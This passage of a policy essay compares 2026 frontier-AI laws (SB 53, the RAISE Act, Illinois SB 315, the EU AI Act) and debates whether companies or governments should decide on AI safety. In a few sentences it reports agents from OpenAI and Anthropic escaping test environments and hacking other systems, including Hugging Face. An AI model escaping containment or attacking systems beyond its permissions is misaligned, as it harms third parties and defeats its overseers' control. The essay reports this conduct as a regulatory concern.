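The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers.

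SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis. That is a tiny sum for these companies; Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The bill was originally tougher. Lawmakers reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for models used internally, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier draft required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

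Companies also write the frameworks the law enforces. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document to comply with SB 53 and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the state enforces. It can also change that document, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. A law like this may encourage companies to promise less, since every promise in the framework adds to their legal risk.

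Enforcement also depends on how people interpret the frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without all the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied because those safeguards were meant for models that could also work by themselves for long periods, but it acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

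New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits make it much easier to check whether a company follows its framework.

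The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Because these duties are law, a company can't escape them by weakening its own safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the law still applies to it.

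Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

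| Law | In force | What companies must disclose | Outside audits | Power to stop a release | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Frameworks; incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal risk assessments, to the state | Not required | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frameworks; incidents within 72 hours | Not required | No | No |
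| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual, from 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Powers over frontier models since August 2026 | Safety documentation and serious incidents, to the Commission | The Commission can evaluate models itself | Yes, within the EU | Not clearly |

The EU's power over training is uncertain because the AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's account of that story, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act would not cover the kind of incident that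 most alarmed Amodei. On December 4, Bloomberg separately reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can sometimes act on conduct that a regulator can't. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot" and has since tightened its controls.

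The attack happened during an internal evaluation, so a win for California could make companies liable for what their models do before release. That would give them a stronger reason to secure training and testing. The case will also test Zuckerberg's argument that the threat of liability gives companies enough reason to be careful.

Lawsuits are slow, though, and usually begin only after something has gone wrong. Even a large judgment would not establish in advance which training runs are too dangerous for companies to start.

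### Proposals for a federal law

On September 29, the companies made new voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord. The same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill on safety reviews for AI models, leaving the companies with no new legal duties from Congress.

Amodei had set out in June what he wanted from Congress. Under his plan, qualified outside testers would check every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

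A confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, seems weaker than this plan. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

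The court's role is defensible because a judge could stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons, and Anthropic had spent much of the year fighting government actions it considered arbitrary. But "imminent" is a demanding standard. By the time officials could prove a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it, particularly if the danger came from a model the company was already using internally.

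Amodei asked for more in November. He proposed a law based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside each company.
4. Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Government and industry pace the frontier as a whole.

Anthropic already assesses its risks and admits evaluators, so those parts of the law would mainly affect its rivals. The speed limits would change more. The proposed wait before using a new model to help improve later ones is several times as long as Anthropic's own. Every American developer would have to observe it, so none would fall behind another by complying. A law would also avoid the need for an antitrust exemption, and no company could undo it by revising its own policy.

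OpenAI's June blueprint also proposed a federal framework. In September, the company proposed requiring safety documentation for reinforcement-learning runs. This would give the government a say in training, which the American state laws do not give it, but OpenAI has not said who should decide whether the documentation is good enough.

### Who gave the companies the right to decide?

Some people object that nobody elected Amodei and Altman to make decisions that affect everyone, even if they make good ones. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) develops this objection by applying six tests from political theory to AI companies' voluntary commitments and five other arrangements. The ratings are strong, adequate, strained and failing.

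| Test | What it asks | Voluntary commitments | EU AI Act | US regulation of AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do the people affected get reasons they could accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Must decision-makers answer to someone who can penalise them? | Failing | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or stop the AI system? | Strained | Adequate | Strong |
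| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Does the lowest effective level of authority decide? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the system keep working if one part fails? | Failing | Adequate | Strained |

The non-domination test comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A servant with a kind master still depends on the master's mood. Similarly, people who are glad that Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks had no say in the decision, and could not have objected effectively if Anthropic had gone ahead.

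Rost made all the ratings alone, using a framework he designed, and acknowledges that another analyst might disagree. His rating for accountability seems a little harsh. He writes that no one outside the companies can impose consequences, but SB 53 lets California penalise a company that breaks its framework, and METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's conclusions. The rating for non-domination is harder to dispute, because neither SB 53 nor an embedded evaluator gives an ordinary person a way to challenge a decision to train a more dangerous model.

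An American law would only partly solve this problem. It would give American voters some influence over the companies, but people in Nigeria or Brazil would still depend on decisions made in Washington and San Francisco.

Amodei has accepted part of the objection. In his January essay he listed AI companies as a source of risk, and admitted that this was awkward for the head of one to say. He pointed out that the companies control large data centres, know more than anyone about how to use the models, and in some cases reach enormous numbers of people every day. If he is right, it would be strange to let the companies alone judge whether they are using that power well.

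### The case for leaving decisions to the companies

Companies can act much faster than governments. OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, while Congress has spent years debating AI without passing a comprehensive safety law. Amodei worries that AI could go from an amusing toy to something as capable as a "country of geniuses" in the time Congress needs to act.

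Companies also know more about their models than governments do. Amodei cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic decisions well. He also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too established to control easily. For these reasons, Anthropic supported transparency laws before it asked for stricter ones. The order against Fable 5 is an example of a blunt decision. It gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to do something it could not do, so American customers lost access too.

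These are good reasons to let companies run their own safety tests and stop a training run without waiting for permission, but weaker reasons to let them decide whether they have kept their promises. An independent inspector could judge that without knowing how to build a model, if the company shared the evidence. The people who understand a model best also usually work for the company that wants to sell it, and their expertise doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

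Another worry is regulatory capture. The state laws make it harder for large companies to use regulation against smaller rivals, because the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But companies can also persuade lawmakers to pass weak rules and override stronger ones, which is closer to what worried critics of Anthropic's leaked bill. A law written mainly by the companies could leave them with nearly as much discretion as they have now, while making them look regulated.

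Government abuse is also a serious danger. A president who can block a model because it might help terrorists could use the same power against a company that criticises him. Lin found that the government had already retaliated against Anthropic in a similar way. Amodei's June plan tries to prevent this by letting the government block models only over four named dangers and by requiring safeguards against political favouritism.

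Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic without a new AI safety law, and Lutnick restricted its models under laws written for other purposes. Without clear rules, companies can still face improvised orders, and the public has no assurance that anyone will stop a dangerous training run. A narrow law with published criteria and quick court appeals could protect companies better than the current arrangement, though it would also take some decisions away from them.
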